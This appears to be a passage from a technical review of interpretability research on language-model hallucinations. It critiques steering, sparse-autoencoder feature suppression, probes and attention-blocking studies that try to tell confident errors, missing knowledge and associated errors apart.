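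Confident errors are not just noise, because they overlapped across prompts more than equally large random sets of errors did. On Natural Questions with the probability measure, the average overlap was 26–41% for confident errors and 5–14% for random sets. But in a smaller comparison of two prompts, the least confident errors also overlapped more than random sets. Part of the consistency may therefore come from certainty being fairly stable across prompts, so the consistency doesn't show that confident errors are a separate class.

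Existing methods for reducing hallucinations did poorly on confident errors. The remedy was often to decline to answer, so a method could succeed without the model finding the right answer. Special prompts worked worst, followed by methods that decline when certainty is low. The certainty-based methods failed partly because the researchers had selected these errors for their high certainty. Probes on hidden states did better. The best probe was trained on a set in which 65% of the examples were confident errors the model made despite having the knowledge. It outperformed existing methods by 1–5%, which Simhi and colleagues call a slight gain.

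### Does a correction show that the knowledge was there?

The argument for using steering as a test is partly sound. Each run uses the same steering vectors for every test question, so they can't contain the answer "polar bear". If Llama names the polar bear after steering, the answer must have come from the question and the model's weights.

But this support matters least for the label "knowledge present", since the model has already answered correctly six times. The label "knowledge absent" is more doubtful, and the evidence for it is that steering usually fails. Steering also fails on about 80% of the errors where the model has the knowledge, so we can infer little from a failure on any single error.

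A correction also tells us little about a single error, because errors from missing knowledge are much more common than errors despite knowledge. On TriviaQA with the realistic prompts, Llama made about 825 errors despite knowledge and never answered 7,356 questions correctly. At the measured rates, steering would correct about 130 errors in the first group and 357 in the second, so nearly three-quarters of the corrected errors would be labeled "knowledge absent". Researchers can use the test to support a difference between the groups, but not to label individual errors.

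Some corrections may also be lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about a river and keeps wrongly placing it in Africa. If steering only made the model pick another continent at random, the new answer would be right one time in six. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues found a few corrections where the model supposedly lacked the knowledge, and they attributed these to labeling mistakes. That is possible, but if some were lucky guesses, then a correction alone doesn't show that the model had the knowledge in the cases labeled that way either.

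A similar ambiguity appears when models reason before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered many encoded facts, and also 5–20% of the facts that models had failed to reproduce even with the original context. They suggest that a model might infer or guess a fact it never encoded, or that their test might have failed to detect an encoded fact. They also found that models could recognize correct answers on multiple-choice questions when they couldn't produce those answers unaided, and six open questions could easily miss such knowledge.

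### A difference of degree

The 2024 paper describes knowledge as a spectrum and studies only its two ends. Dropping the middle makes the labels cleaner but also removes the cases that would show whether the two groups blend into each other.

The middle may also be larger than the 3–5% that the researchers dropped. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time at temperature 1, the right answer's share falls to about 16% at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, and there is a 43% chance that all five samples do too. A partly known fact could therefore easily be labeled "knowledge absent".

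A single scale could also produce the steering results. Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.5 on every question, and that each question has two possible answers. A right answer with a probability of 45% rises to 55% and becomes the more likely one, while a right answer with a probability of 10% rises to only 14% and remains less likely. Errors despite knowledge are probably closer to the first case, because the model gave the right answer six times before a change of prompt led it to a wrong one. Steering would then correct more of these errors even if it affected both groups in the same way.

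The paper also uses a different steering vector for each kind of error, which makes the results harder to compare. The vector for errors despite knowledge comes from comparing wrong and right answers to questions the model knows. The vector for errors from missing knowledge comes from comparing questions the model doesn't know with questions it does. This second vector may mainly capture how familiar the subject is, which would make it worse at correcting answers. Applying each vector to both groups of errors would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report a control with random vectors of the same length, which would show how many errors any disturbance corrects.

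Even with these controls, the experiment would be only half of a double dissociation. Steering corrected a larger share of the errors where knowledge was present, but the paper has no second intervention that corrected a larger share where it was absent. Kim and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, supplying outside information, but the methods they tested also corrected fewer of the errors that no rewording fixes than of the errors that some rewording fixes. They suggest that these methods may not have supplied the missing facts. Until an intervention reverses the pattern, we can't rule out that errors from missing knowledge are harder to correct by any means.

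### How much depends on the steering method

The size of the effect changed a lot when Simhi and colleagues tried other ways of steering Llama on Natural Questions. The table shows their validation results for one type of prompt, using the vector for each kind of error. The last column gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct when they steered with the vector for errors made despite knowledge.

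| Where they added the vector | α | Corrected, knowledge absent | Corrected, knowledge present | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after a layer | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed-forward output | 5 | 2% | 32% | 85% |
| Attention output | 5 | 2% | 15% | 93% |
| 48 attention heads | 5 | 2% | 13% | 98% |
| 48 attention heads | 10 | 4% | 29% | 90% |

They chose the heads with α = 5 because this did the least damage to correct answers. The gap between the groups appeared wherever the model could still answer, which is some evidence for the labels. But a researcher who steered only the hidden state would have found no corrections in either group, and could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge in every case.

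Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Detection Without Correction*. They steered seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions, adding a vector to the hidden state at one layer just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any errors. At least some of those errors probably involved knowledge that the model had but didn't use. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the vector had no causal role or the steering was badly set up.

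Other experiments from 2026 included the random controls that HACK lacks. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on medical questions. Probes detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77–0.86, but targeted steering never did significantly better than the controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the neurons most associated with errors affected the output slightly more than changing random neurons (0.012 against 0.008), but the difference could have been due to chance. Some datasets contained too few errors for a fair test. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports a similar result for Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model. Switching off the neurons that best predicted errors, or tripling their activity, changed error rates by less than one percentage point.

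None of these studies sorted the errors by knowledge, so they neither replicate nor refute HACK. If steering worked only on a minority of errors, an average over all of them could hide the effect. The closest independent support comes from Kim and colleagues, who based their labels on rewording rather than on six answers to one prompt. When they added the invitation to say "I don't know" to their labeling, the correction rates still differed, at 30% against 2%. But their results, like the steering results, would also fit a single scale.

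A stronger steering test would keep the partly known questions and group them by how many of the six answers were correct. The researchers would apply the same vectors to every group, along with random vectors of the same length, and compare questions with similar numbers of possible answers. A gradual rise in corrections from one group to the next would suggest that missing and unused knowledge lie on a continuum. A sharp jump that random vectors did not produce would be better evidence that they are different in kind.

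## Suppressing features to separate uncertainty from error

Suppressing sparse autoencoder features one at a time is in principle more precise than using a steering vector, which may mix several kinds of information. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* to test whether the same features accompany a model's uncertainty and its wrong answers. They conclude that uncertainty and correctness are "distinct internal phenomena". Their results support a weaker conclusion, but their procedure would be a useful template for testing error categories.

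### Sorting the features

Patel and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and the entropy of the probabilities over the four options as its uncertainty. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They split 14,042 questions into two halves, one for finding features and one for testing them.
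2. In the first half, they called the model confident on the quarter of the questions with the lowest entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest. They dropped the rest.
3. They used published sparse autoencoders, one per layer, to measure how active each feature was at the last token of the question.
4. To find signs of uncertainty, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. To find signs of error, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. In each case they looked for features that were significantly more active in the uncertain or wrong group (p < 0.05 on a rank test).
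5. They called a feature an uncertainty feature if it passed only the uncertainty comparison, and an incorrectness feature if it passed only the error comparison. They called features that passed both "confounded". We can call these mixed features.
6. They suppressed up to five features per layer from each class, one at a time, starting with those that differed most between the groups. They kept a feature if suppressing it lowered the average entropy without lowering accuracy. Finally, they suppressed all the features they had kept at once and measured the effect on the second half of the questions.

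If a feature has activation *z* and direction *d*, suppressing it changes the hidden state *h* to

h′ = h − z·d

The rest of the hidden state stays the same, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Patel and colleagues also checked that running the autoencoder without suppressing any feature had no effect, though the formula guarantees this.

Neither comparison includes the uncertain wrong answers. Confident wrong answers correspond roughly to mistaken beliefs and uncertain wrong ones to confusion, so a test of our categories would have to compare those two groups directly. The test would also need open-ended questions for fabrication to be possible.

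### Results

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty features found | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness features found | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed features found | 102 | 934 |
| Worst accuracy loss from suppressing one uncertainty feature | 10.21 points | 8.70 points |
| Average accuracy change from suppressing one incorrectness feature | −0.03 points | −0.01 points |
| Accuracy before and after suppressing the selected mixed features | 61.91% → 63.01% | 67.65% → 67.85% |
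| Entropy before and after suppressing the selected mixed features | 0.824 → 0.205 | 0.529 → 0.278 |

Of the incorrectness features tested, 68% of the 137 on Llama and 42% of the 195 on Gemma had almost no effect on accuracy. The average change on Llama was about two questions out of 7,000, although gains and losses may have canceled out.

Only suppressing the selected mixed features (55 on Llama and 39 on Gemma) raised accuracy noticeably. Suppressing equal numbers of random features that had passed the same selection changed almost nothing. The gain was about 77 questions on Llama but only about 14 on Gemma. If suppression switched 200 of Gemma's answers between right and wrong, a net gain of 14 could easily be luck. Accuracy also rose, by 0.16 to 0.81 points, in all six tests in which Patel and colleagues selected features on one set of questions and suppressed them on another.

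Mixed features were also the best of the three classes at predicting errors. Three of them, from layer 18 of Llama, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. If Llama answered only the 53% of questions with the highest predicted chance of a correct answer, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. Output entropy predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, so a developer could probably get the same benefit without using the model's internal features.

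### Are uncertainty and error distinct?

A double dissociation would need one intervention that changes only uncertainty and another that changes only accuracy. Patel and colleagues have a reasonable candidate for the first. When they suppressed 63 uncertainty features together in Llama, entropy fell by 0.38 and accuracy hardly changed, though they had chosen those features partly because suppressing each one did not reduce accuracy. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Steering changed the probability the model assigned to its own answer but not how often it was right. No intervention in either experiment changed accuracy without also changing uncertainty. Suppressing the incorrectness features, the obvious candidates, had almost no effect on accuracy or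 entropy.

Patel and colleagues describe uncertainty features as essential, incorrectness features as inert and mixed features as harmful, but these labels don't fit the classes as a whole. They base "essential" largely on the worst uncertainty features, but "inert" on the average incorrectness feature. The mixed features also differ greatly among themselves. When Patel and colleagues selected mixed features only for lowering entropy, they kept 86 instead of 55, and suppressing those 86 cut Llama's accuracy by 10.78 points. The model evidently relied on some of the 31 additional features.

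Suppression probably made Llama much more overconfident, because entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205 while accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Assuming natural logarithms, that fall in entropy is what we would see if the probability Llama gave its preferred option rose from 76% to 96% on every question. Most of suppression's effect resembles lowering the temperature, which reduces entropy without changing the most probable answer.

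### Unstable classes and uncorrected tests

The classes also depend on the cutoff between confident and uncertain. When Patel and colleagues split at the median instead of using only the two outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features (about 19 of 255) and 16.4% of Gemma's stayed in their class. Most of the others became mixed features. On Llama, the new split gives roughly 320 uncertainty features, 90 incorrectness features and 470 mixed ones, making the mixed class the largest instead of the smallest.

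Patel and colleagues reply that they tested the features from the stricter split, which separates the classes most cleanly. But if most incorrectness features are mixed under another reasonable definition, it is hard to argue that one class is inherently inert and the other inherently harmful.

One likely reason for the instability is that the error comparison doesn't hold uncertainty fixed. Wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones, probably even among answers counted as confident. A feature that tracks only entropy could therefore pass both comparisons and look mixed. The median split makes this more likely because it widens the range of entropies in the confident group. Pairing each wrong answer with a right one of nearly the same entropy would remove most of the problem.

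Patel and colleagues report testing thousands of features without correcting for multiple comparisons, which they list as a limitation. Suppose they tested 10,000 features that had nothing to do with errors. At p < 0.05, about 500 would differ significantly by chance, and about 250 of those would be more active on wrong answers. This is close to the number of incorrectness features they found on Llama, so some of those features may be inert because they never had any real connection with errors. Classifiers that used only incorrectness features did little better than guessing on new questions, which supports this explanation.

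In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gives an example of correcting for testing many features. He tested 512 features of a small model, Pythia-70M, for a link with the sentiment of a text, using a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. He kept 129 features, of which we should expect no more than about 13 to be false discoveries. Patel and colleagues' lack of such a correction matters less for the gains from suppressing mixed features, because they measured those gains on questions they hadn't used to select the features.

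### Uncertainty features near the output

The uncertainty feature whose suppression lowered Llama's score by 10.21 points was at layer 31, at the very end of the model. The differences between confident and uncertain answers were also largest in the late layers. We would expect this even without a separate uncertainty mechanism, since the final hidden state determines the entropy of the options.

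Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that a feature's role tends to depend on its layer. Features in the first half of the layers mostly matched the words that activated them, while those in the last third mostly matched the words they made the model more likely to write. Few features did both. For example, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it did not make the model write about that concept. Strengthening a feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair.

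A late uncertainty feature might therefore just add to the score of one answer. Suppose a feature raises the score of option B and is most active when the scores of B and C are close. It will be more active on uncertain questions, and suppressing it will make the model switch to C on some of them, which lowers accuracy if B was usually right. Such a feature helps produce the answer, and its link with uncertainty is a side effect.

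Other late components seem to adjust uncertainty itself. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer that rescale the hidden state, which changes the output's entropy but has little effect on the ranking of tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed average prediction error by only 0.1%. The feature at layer 31 must work differently, because suppressing it changed which option ranked first.

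### Why a feature that tracks errors may not cause them

Patel and colleagues chose features by how their activity varied with the model's answers, then suppressed them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) cites this as an example of a common practice, and proves that observing how features' activity varies with a model's answers generally isn't enough to determine what suppressing those features will do.

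Suppose two features are always equally active on natural prompts, but the model uses only one of them. Both correlate perfectly with the output, so no amount of data from natural prompts can show which one the model uses. Suppressing them one at a time can, because the output doesn't change when we suppress the unused feature.

Guo and colleagues make this precise by defining the first-order effect of an intervention, which is an estimate that becomes exact for very small changes:

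α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

H is the model's hidden states, Δ(H) is the change the researcher makes to them, and F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each number in H, and E is the average over prompts. Natural prompts show only how F varies among the hidden states they produce. For instance, two prompts give us the output at two points, but no information about how it changes at right angles to the line between them. If an intervention moves the hidden states in such a direction on average, its effect could have any size and either sign and still be consistent with the same observations.

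This limit applies to correlations, rank tests and probes. A researcher with access to the model's weights can get around it by calculating the gradient, which takes one backward pass (the calculation developers use in training) per prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested both approaches on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. When suppressing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes predicted this correctly in 17–35% of cases.

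The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes used only the last token, where many of the features were never active, so they predicted that suppressing those features would have no effect. A better-designed probe might avoid some of these failures. The tests also covered only one layer per model.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Suppressing the feature that a standard importance score ranked first barely changed that probability. Suppressing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the hidden states only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, but the pattern held more widely. In every combination of model and task, features chosen by gradient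 had larger average effects on new prompts than features chosen by rank tests.

Patel and colleagues may therefore have missed features that contribute to errors. They tested the five features per layer that differed most between right and wrong answers, which may not be the five that most influence the answer. Ranking all the features by gradient first would give a fairer test of whether any of them affects only accuracy.

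Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when they told it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked features once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by gradient. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Suppressing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller on statements they had not used in the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%.

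Even the influential features did not control whether the model was right. In a test on 800 statements, suppressing them changed 86 answers from true to false and only four from false to true, and accuracy did not rise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar problem with code. Features predicted incorrect code well, but steering with features corrected only 4% of the faulty programs and broke 15% of the working ones.

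### Information spread over many features

Individual incorrectness features could also have little effect because the model spreads the relevant information over many of them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *The Confidence Manifold*. They had 11 models read correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions, and trained probes to tell the answers apart. They use "confidence" to mean the internal sign of correctness that these probes detect, not low entropy.

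Cho and colleagues tested 24,576 features in the middle layer of GPT-2 and found 307 that correlated with correctness after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The best of these explained less than 6% of the variation between correct and incorrect answers, while a linear probe explained at least 35%. They conclude that confidence is "distributed across many features". However, they examined features in only one layer of one small model, and their probes worked best in a different layer.

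A probe can combine many features into a single direction. For example, seven unrelated features that each explain 5% of the variation would explain 35% when combined. Across all 11 models, Cho and colleagues' probes worked best with only two to eight dimensions of the hidden state. In five models, the team also swapped parts of the hidden states between correct and incorrect answers, and found that at most five dimensions carried the causal effect.

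If error signals in Llama have the same structure, suppressing one feature at a time would miss them because each feature contributes so little. Steering along a whole direction changes many features at once. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the direction their probe had found, its error rate on new TruthfulQA questions ranged from 52% to 61%, depending on the strength and sign of the vector. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Steering could supply the missing half of the double dissociation if it changed the model's error rate without changing its entropy.

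Later components can also compensate for a suppressed feature (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026), so a feature may contribute to errors even if suppressing it has no measurable effect.

A model may not represent confidence in a single place, whether confidence means an internal signal that predicts errors or the rating the model states in words. The direction that separated correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA was almost at right angles to the one for another dataset, HaluEval. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) likewise finds several directions that predict errors. For stated confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced part of the information to one token, from which the model later retrieves it to write its rating. Restoring the hidden state at that token after disrupting the model's computation recovered only part of the original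 rating, which suggests that the model also uses other routes.

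## Errors produced by the same process as correct answers

The experiments described so far started with errors and looked inside the model for something that set them apart. Researchers can also start by establishing how a model recalls a fact correctly, then check whether its wrong answers arise the same way.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The sentence gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). From about 1,200 sentences per model, Geva and colleagues worked out three steps:

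1. The early layers enrich the subject. The hidden state at the last token of the subject's name gathers many things associated with it. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Most of this material comes from the early feed-forward networks.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In the upper layers, the last token uses the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched subject, mostly through attention.

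The evidence for the order of the steps comes from attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another in a chosen band of layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right attribute by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35–45%.

In the third step, attention selects among candidate attributes. When it ranked the correct attribute first, that attribute had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state. GPT-2 showed this kind of extraction on 68% of the sentences, so the account does not cover every answer. The process may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention and less on feed-forward networks to recall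 facts.

Geva and colleagues studied only sentences that the models completed correctly, but none of the three steps checks whether the attribute is true. Suppose a model is given "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Enriching the subject might bring up both Honolulu, the right answer, and Chicago, where he taught law and which is strongly associated with him in the training data. If the last step extracts Chicago, the model makes an error through the same steps that would have produced Honolulu.

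### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. The version published in July 2026 has the milder title *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. The paper uses Obama and Chicago only as an illustration. Its 12,293 test prompts ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because these questions have one answer that is hard to guess from the person's name.

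Each model answered every prompt by greedy decoding. Cheang and colleagues then ran the prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that the model had to answer without reading the name. They compared the two output distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P / M) measures how far P departs from M, the average of P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M). It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, suppose a model chooses between two cities and gives Chicago a probability of 90% when it has access to Obama's name. If blocking the name lowers this to 10%, the divergence is 0.53. If blocking the name lowers it only to 80%, the divergence is 0.01, so the name hardly affected the answer.

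Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers, assuming that correct answers depend on the subject. They called wrong answers above the threshold associated hallucinations and those below it unassociated hallucinations. We call them associated and unassociated errors.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
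| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

### Similar routes and similar hidden states

Cheang and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they corrupted the subject's representation, blocked attention from the subject to the last token, or corrupted the last token's representation. For correct answers, the largest effects came from intervening on the subject in early layers, attention in middle layers, and the last token in late layers, much as Geva and colleagues' account predicts. Associated errors showed the same pattern, while every intervention had a smaller effect on unassociated errors.

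Cheang and colleagues also compared the hidden states without intervening on the model. In Llama, the subject's hidden states were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, with a ratio of 0.99. For unassociated errors, the ratio was already 0.96 in the first layer and fell further by the middle layers. They attribute the difference to how well the model learned about the subject in training. For unassociated errors, the inputs to the feed-forward networks also matched the main directions of those networks' weights less closely.

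The hidden states at the last token start out similar across prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity falls to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to 0.5 among unassociated errors. This makes sense if little information about the person reaches the last token in the unassociated cases, because the prompts are otherwise nearly identical ("The name of the father of … is").

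Most unassociated errors were about obscure people. When Llama was asked about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Associated errors made up 14% of its answers about the most popular people. A model can make an associated error about a person only if it has learned some associations with them.

### Detection and refusal

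If the same process produces associated errors and correct answers, a detector should be poor at telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 more of each. The table shows the AUROC for Llama.

| Information used by the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
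| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A benchmark that pools the two kinds of error would hide this gap. It could also mislead someone comparing detectors, since the scores would depend on how many associated errors each benchmark contained.

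Refusal training had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

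The 2025 version's conclusion that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states" is stronger than the results support. An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is too low for a useful detector but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The hidden state differed between many associated errors and correct answers, even though the answer's probability did not distinguish them. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that hidden states "primarily reflect" whether the model is recalling stored knowledge.

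Better probes might also find more. Each of these detectors had only 2,000 training examples, and the one that scored 0.69 read only the last layer, whereas the error-detection probes of Orgad and colleagues had 10,000 questions and worked best on the answer tokens. But comparing hidden states with only one output measure at a time can make hidden states seem more useful than they are. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's outputs into a single baseline, and adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

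### How much follows from the labels

Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking both to define the two kinds of error and to compare them. They counted an error as associated only if blocking attention to the subject changed the output a lot. The result that blocking has a large effect on associated errors and a small one on the rest therefore follows from the definition.

The two interventions that don't block attention agree with the one that does. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because the subject's tokens can influence the answer only through attention. If blocking attention to the subject's name hardly changes the answer, we would expect corrupting the name's representation to change it little too. We would expect the same from corrupting the last token's representation, if the corrupted version differs from the original mainly in its information about the subject.

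The threshold also creates an imbalance between associated errors and correct answers. Associated errors must have a divergence at least as high as the average correct answer, so they all rely strongly on the subject. Correct answers can have any divergence, and if their divergences are spread evenly around the average, about half would have counted as unassociated had they been wrong. The unassociated group may contain errors that rely on the subject to very different degrees. If the threshold were 0.50, errors with divergences of 0.49 and 0.01 would get the same label, although the first depends on the subject about as much as a typical correct answer does.

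A fairer comparison would also apply the threshold to the correct answers. It would compare associated errors with correct answers that rely strongly on the subject, and unassociated errors with correct answers that rely on it weakly. If a probe could no longer separate the unassociated errors from the correct answers matched to them, its 0.93 would reflect how strongly an answer relies on the subject, not whether the answer is wrong.

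Fame could also explain the best probe's AUROC of 0.93. Page views alone gave 0.87, so a probe that did little more than distinguish well-known people from obscure ones would score nearly as high. Fame could explain the smaller hidden states too. Matching the groups for popularity would show how much of the difference remains.

The probes' poor detection of associated errors is better evidence for a shared process than the interventions are. Associated errors are selected for relying strongly on the subject, but this does not force them to resemble correct answers in every respect. If the model's hidden states clearly differed between false and correct answers, a probe could have detected the difference in associated errors as easily as in other errors.

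### Same route, different choices

Two answers can come from the same process in a model and still differ in what happens at individual steps. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, divided errors by the step of recall that seemed to fail. They checked whether the true answer ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If it never did, they attributed the error to the enrichment step. If it did, the model had retrieved the answer but failed to extract it.

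In Llama-2, 78% of errors were extraction failures and 22% were enrichment failures, compared with 33% and 67% in GPT-J. Yu and colleagues replaced parts of the computation with the corresponding parts from a run in which the model preferred the true answer. Replacing the output of upper-layer attention worked best for correcting extraction failures, and replacing the output of lower feed-forward networks worked best for enrichment failures. This is closer to a double dissociation than the results of the steering and suppression experiments, but Yu and colleagues defined the categories by mechanism, not by the pattern of answers.

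In the Obama example, the model retrieves both cities but picks Chicago, which is an extraction failure. Yu and colleagues treat this as a malfunction of attention. Yet they found that in extraction failures the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one (1.69 against 1.17, measured from the model's input vectors). Attention may select the candidate most strongly associated with the subject, which is usually the true one. If so, the same rule produces both correct answers and extraction failures, and only the strengths of the associations differ.

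Whether this counts as one mechanism or two is partly a matter of convention. It is more useful for someone building a detector to know whether errors differ from correct answers in the same way across many questions. A model's preference for Chicago over Honolulu doesn't show what an error about someone's date of birth would look like.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, did find a common pattern in how right and wrong answers differ inside the model. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the same fact in different wordings and kept facts for which it gave both right and wrong answers. This controls for the subject's fame, unlike Cheang and colleagues' comparison. They converted the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities to see when the eventual answer emerged. The probability of right answers tended to rise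 steeply around layer 20 of 32. Wrong answers were weakly visible from earlier layers and became clearly readable only in the last two. A classifier that used the shape of these probability curves detected errors with 88% success.

That result is evidence against a single process, but it covers more than wrong entities. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of the errors by hand, and only around half named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, such as "not clear from the provided biographical information" when the prompt asked for Isaac Barrow's profession. Recognizing the start of such a reply may be much easier for a classifier than telling Chicago from Honolulu. The prompts that produced right and wrong answers were also worded differently, which could affect the curves. A better test would compare only wrong entities with correct answers, using the same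 prompt wordings for both.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a difference in process between wrong and correct answers. When models answered Natural Questions items incorrectly, the modules involved in retrieving facts stayed active, but the links between several of them weakened. The comparison did not separate associated from unassociated errors, so the weaker links could come mainly from unassociated errors.

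### Are associated errors mistaken beliefs?

Associated errors may correspond to mistaken beliefs, and unassociated errors to fabrications. A strong association with Chicago should produce "Chicago" in most samples, while a model with no useful information about a person could name a different father each time. Cheang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the models' output distributions had low entropy for correct answers and associated errors and higher entropy for unassociated errors.

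Cheang and colleagues also ran one small test of consistency, sampling five answers at temperature 0.7 for each of 200 prompts per class. They scored how well the five answers agreed. This score separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 in both models, while the AUROC for associated errors was 0.62. They take this to mean that associated errors are about as consistent as correct answers.

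However, the AUROC only compares the two classes and doesn't measure how consistent either one is. Suppose we score a prompt as 1 if all five answers agree and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is 0.62 if 80% of correct answers and 56% of associated errors score 1, but it is also 0.62 if the figures are 30% and 6%. In the first case, most associated errors could be mistaken beliefs, while in the second, very few would show complete agreement. The paper does not report how the answers in each class were distributed, so equating associated errors with mistaken beliefs remains a conjecture.

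The two classifications can also disagree in principle. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person with a Korean name. Asked for the person's father, it might give a different Korean name in every sample, but switch to English names when the subject is blocked. The divergence would be high, so the error would count as associated, but the samples would be classified as fabrication. Another model might answer "John" for every unfamiliar person. Blocking the subject would change nothing, so the error would count as unassociated, but the samples would be classified as a mistaken belief.

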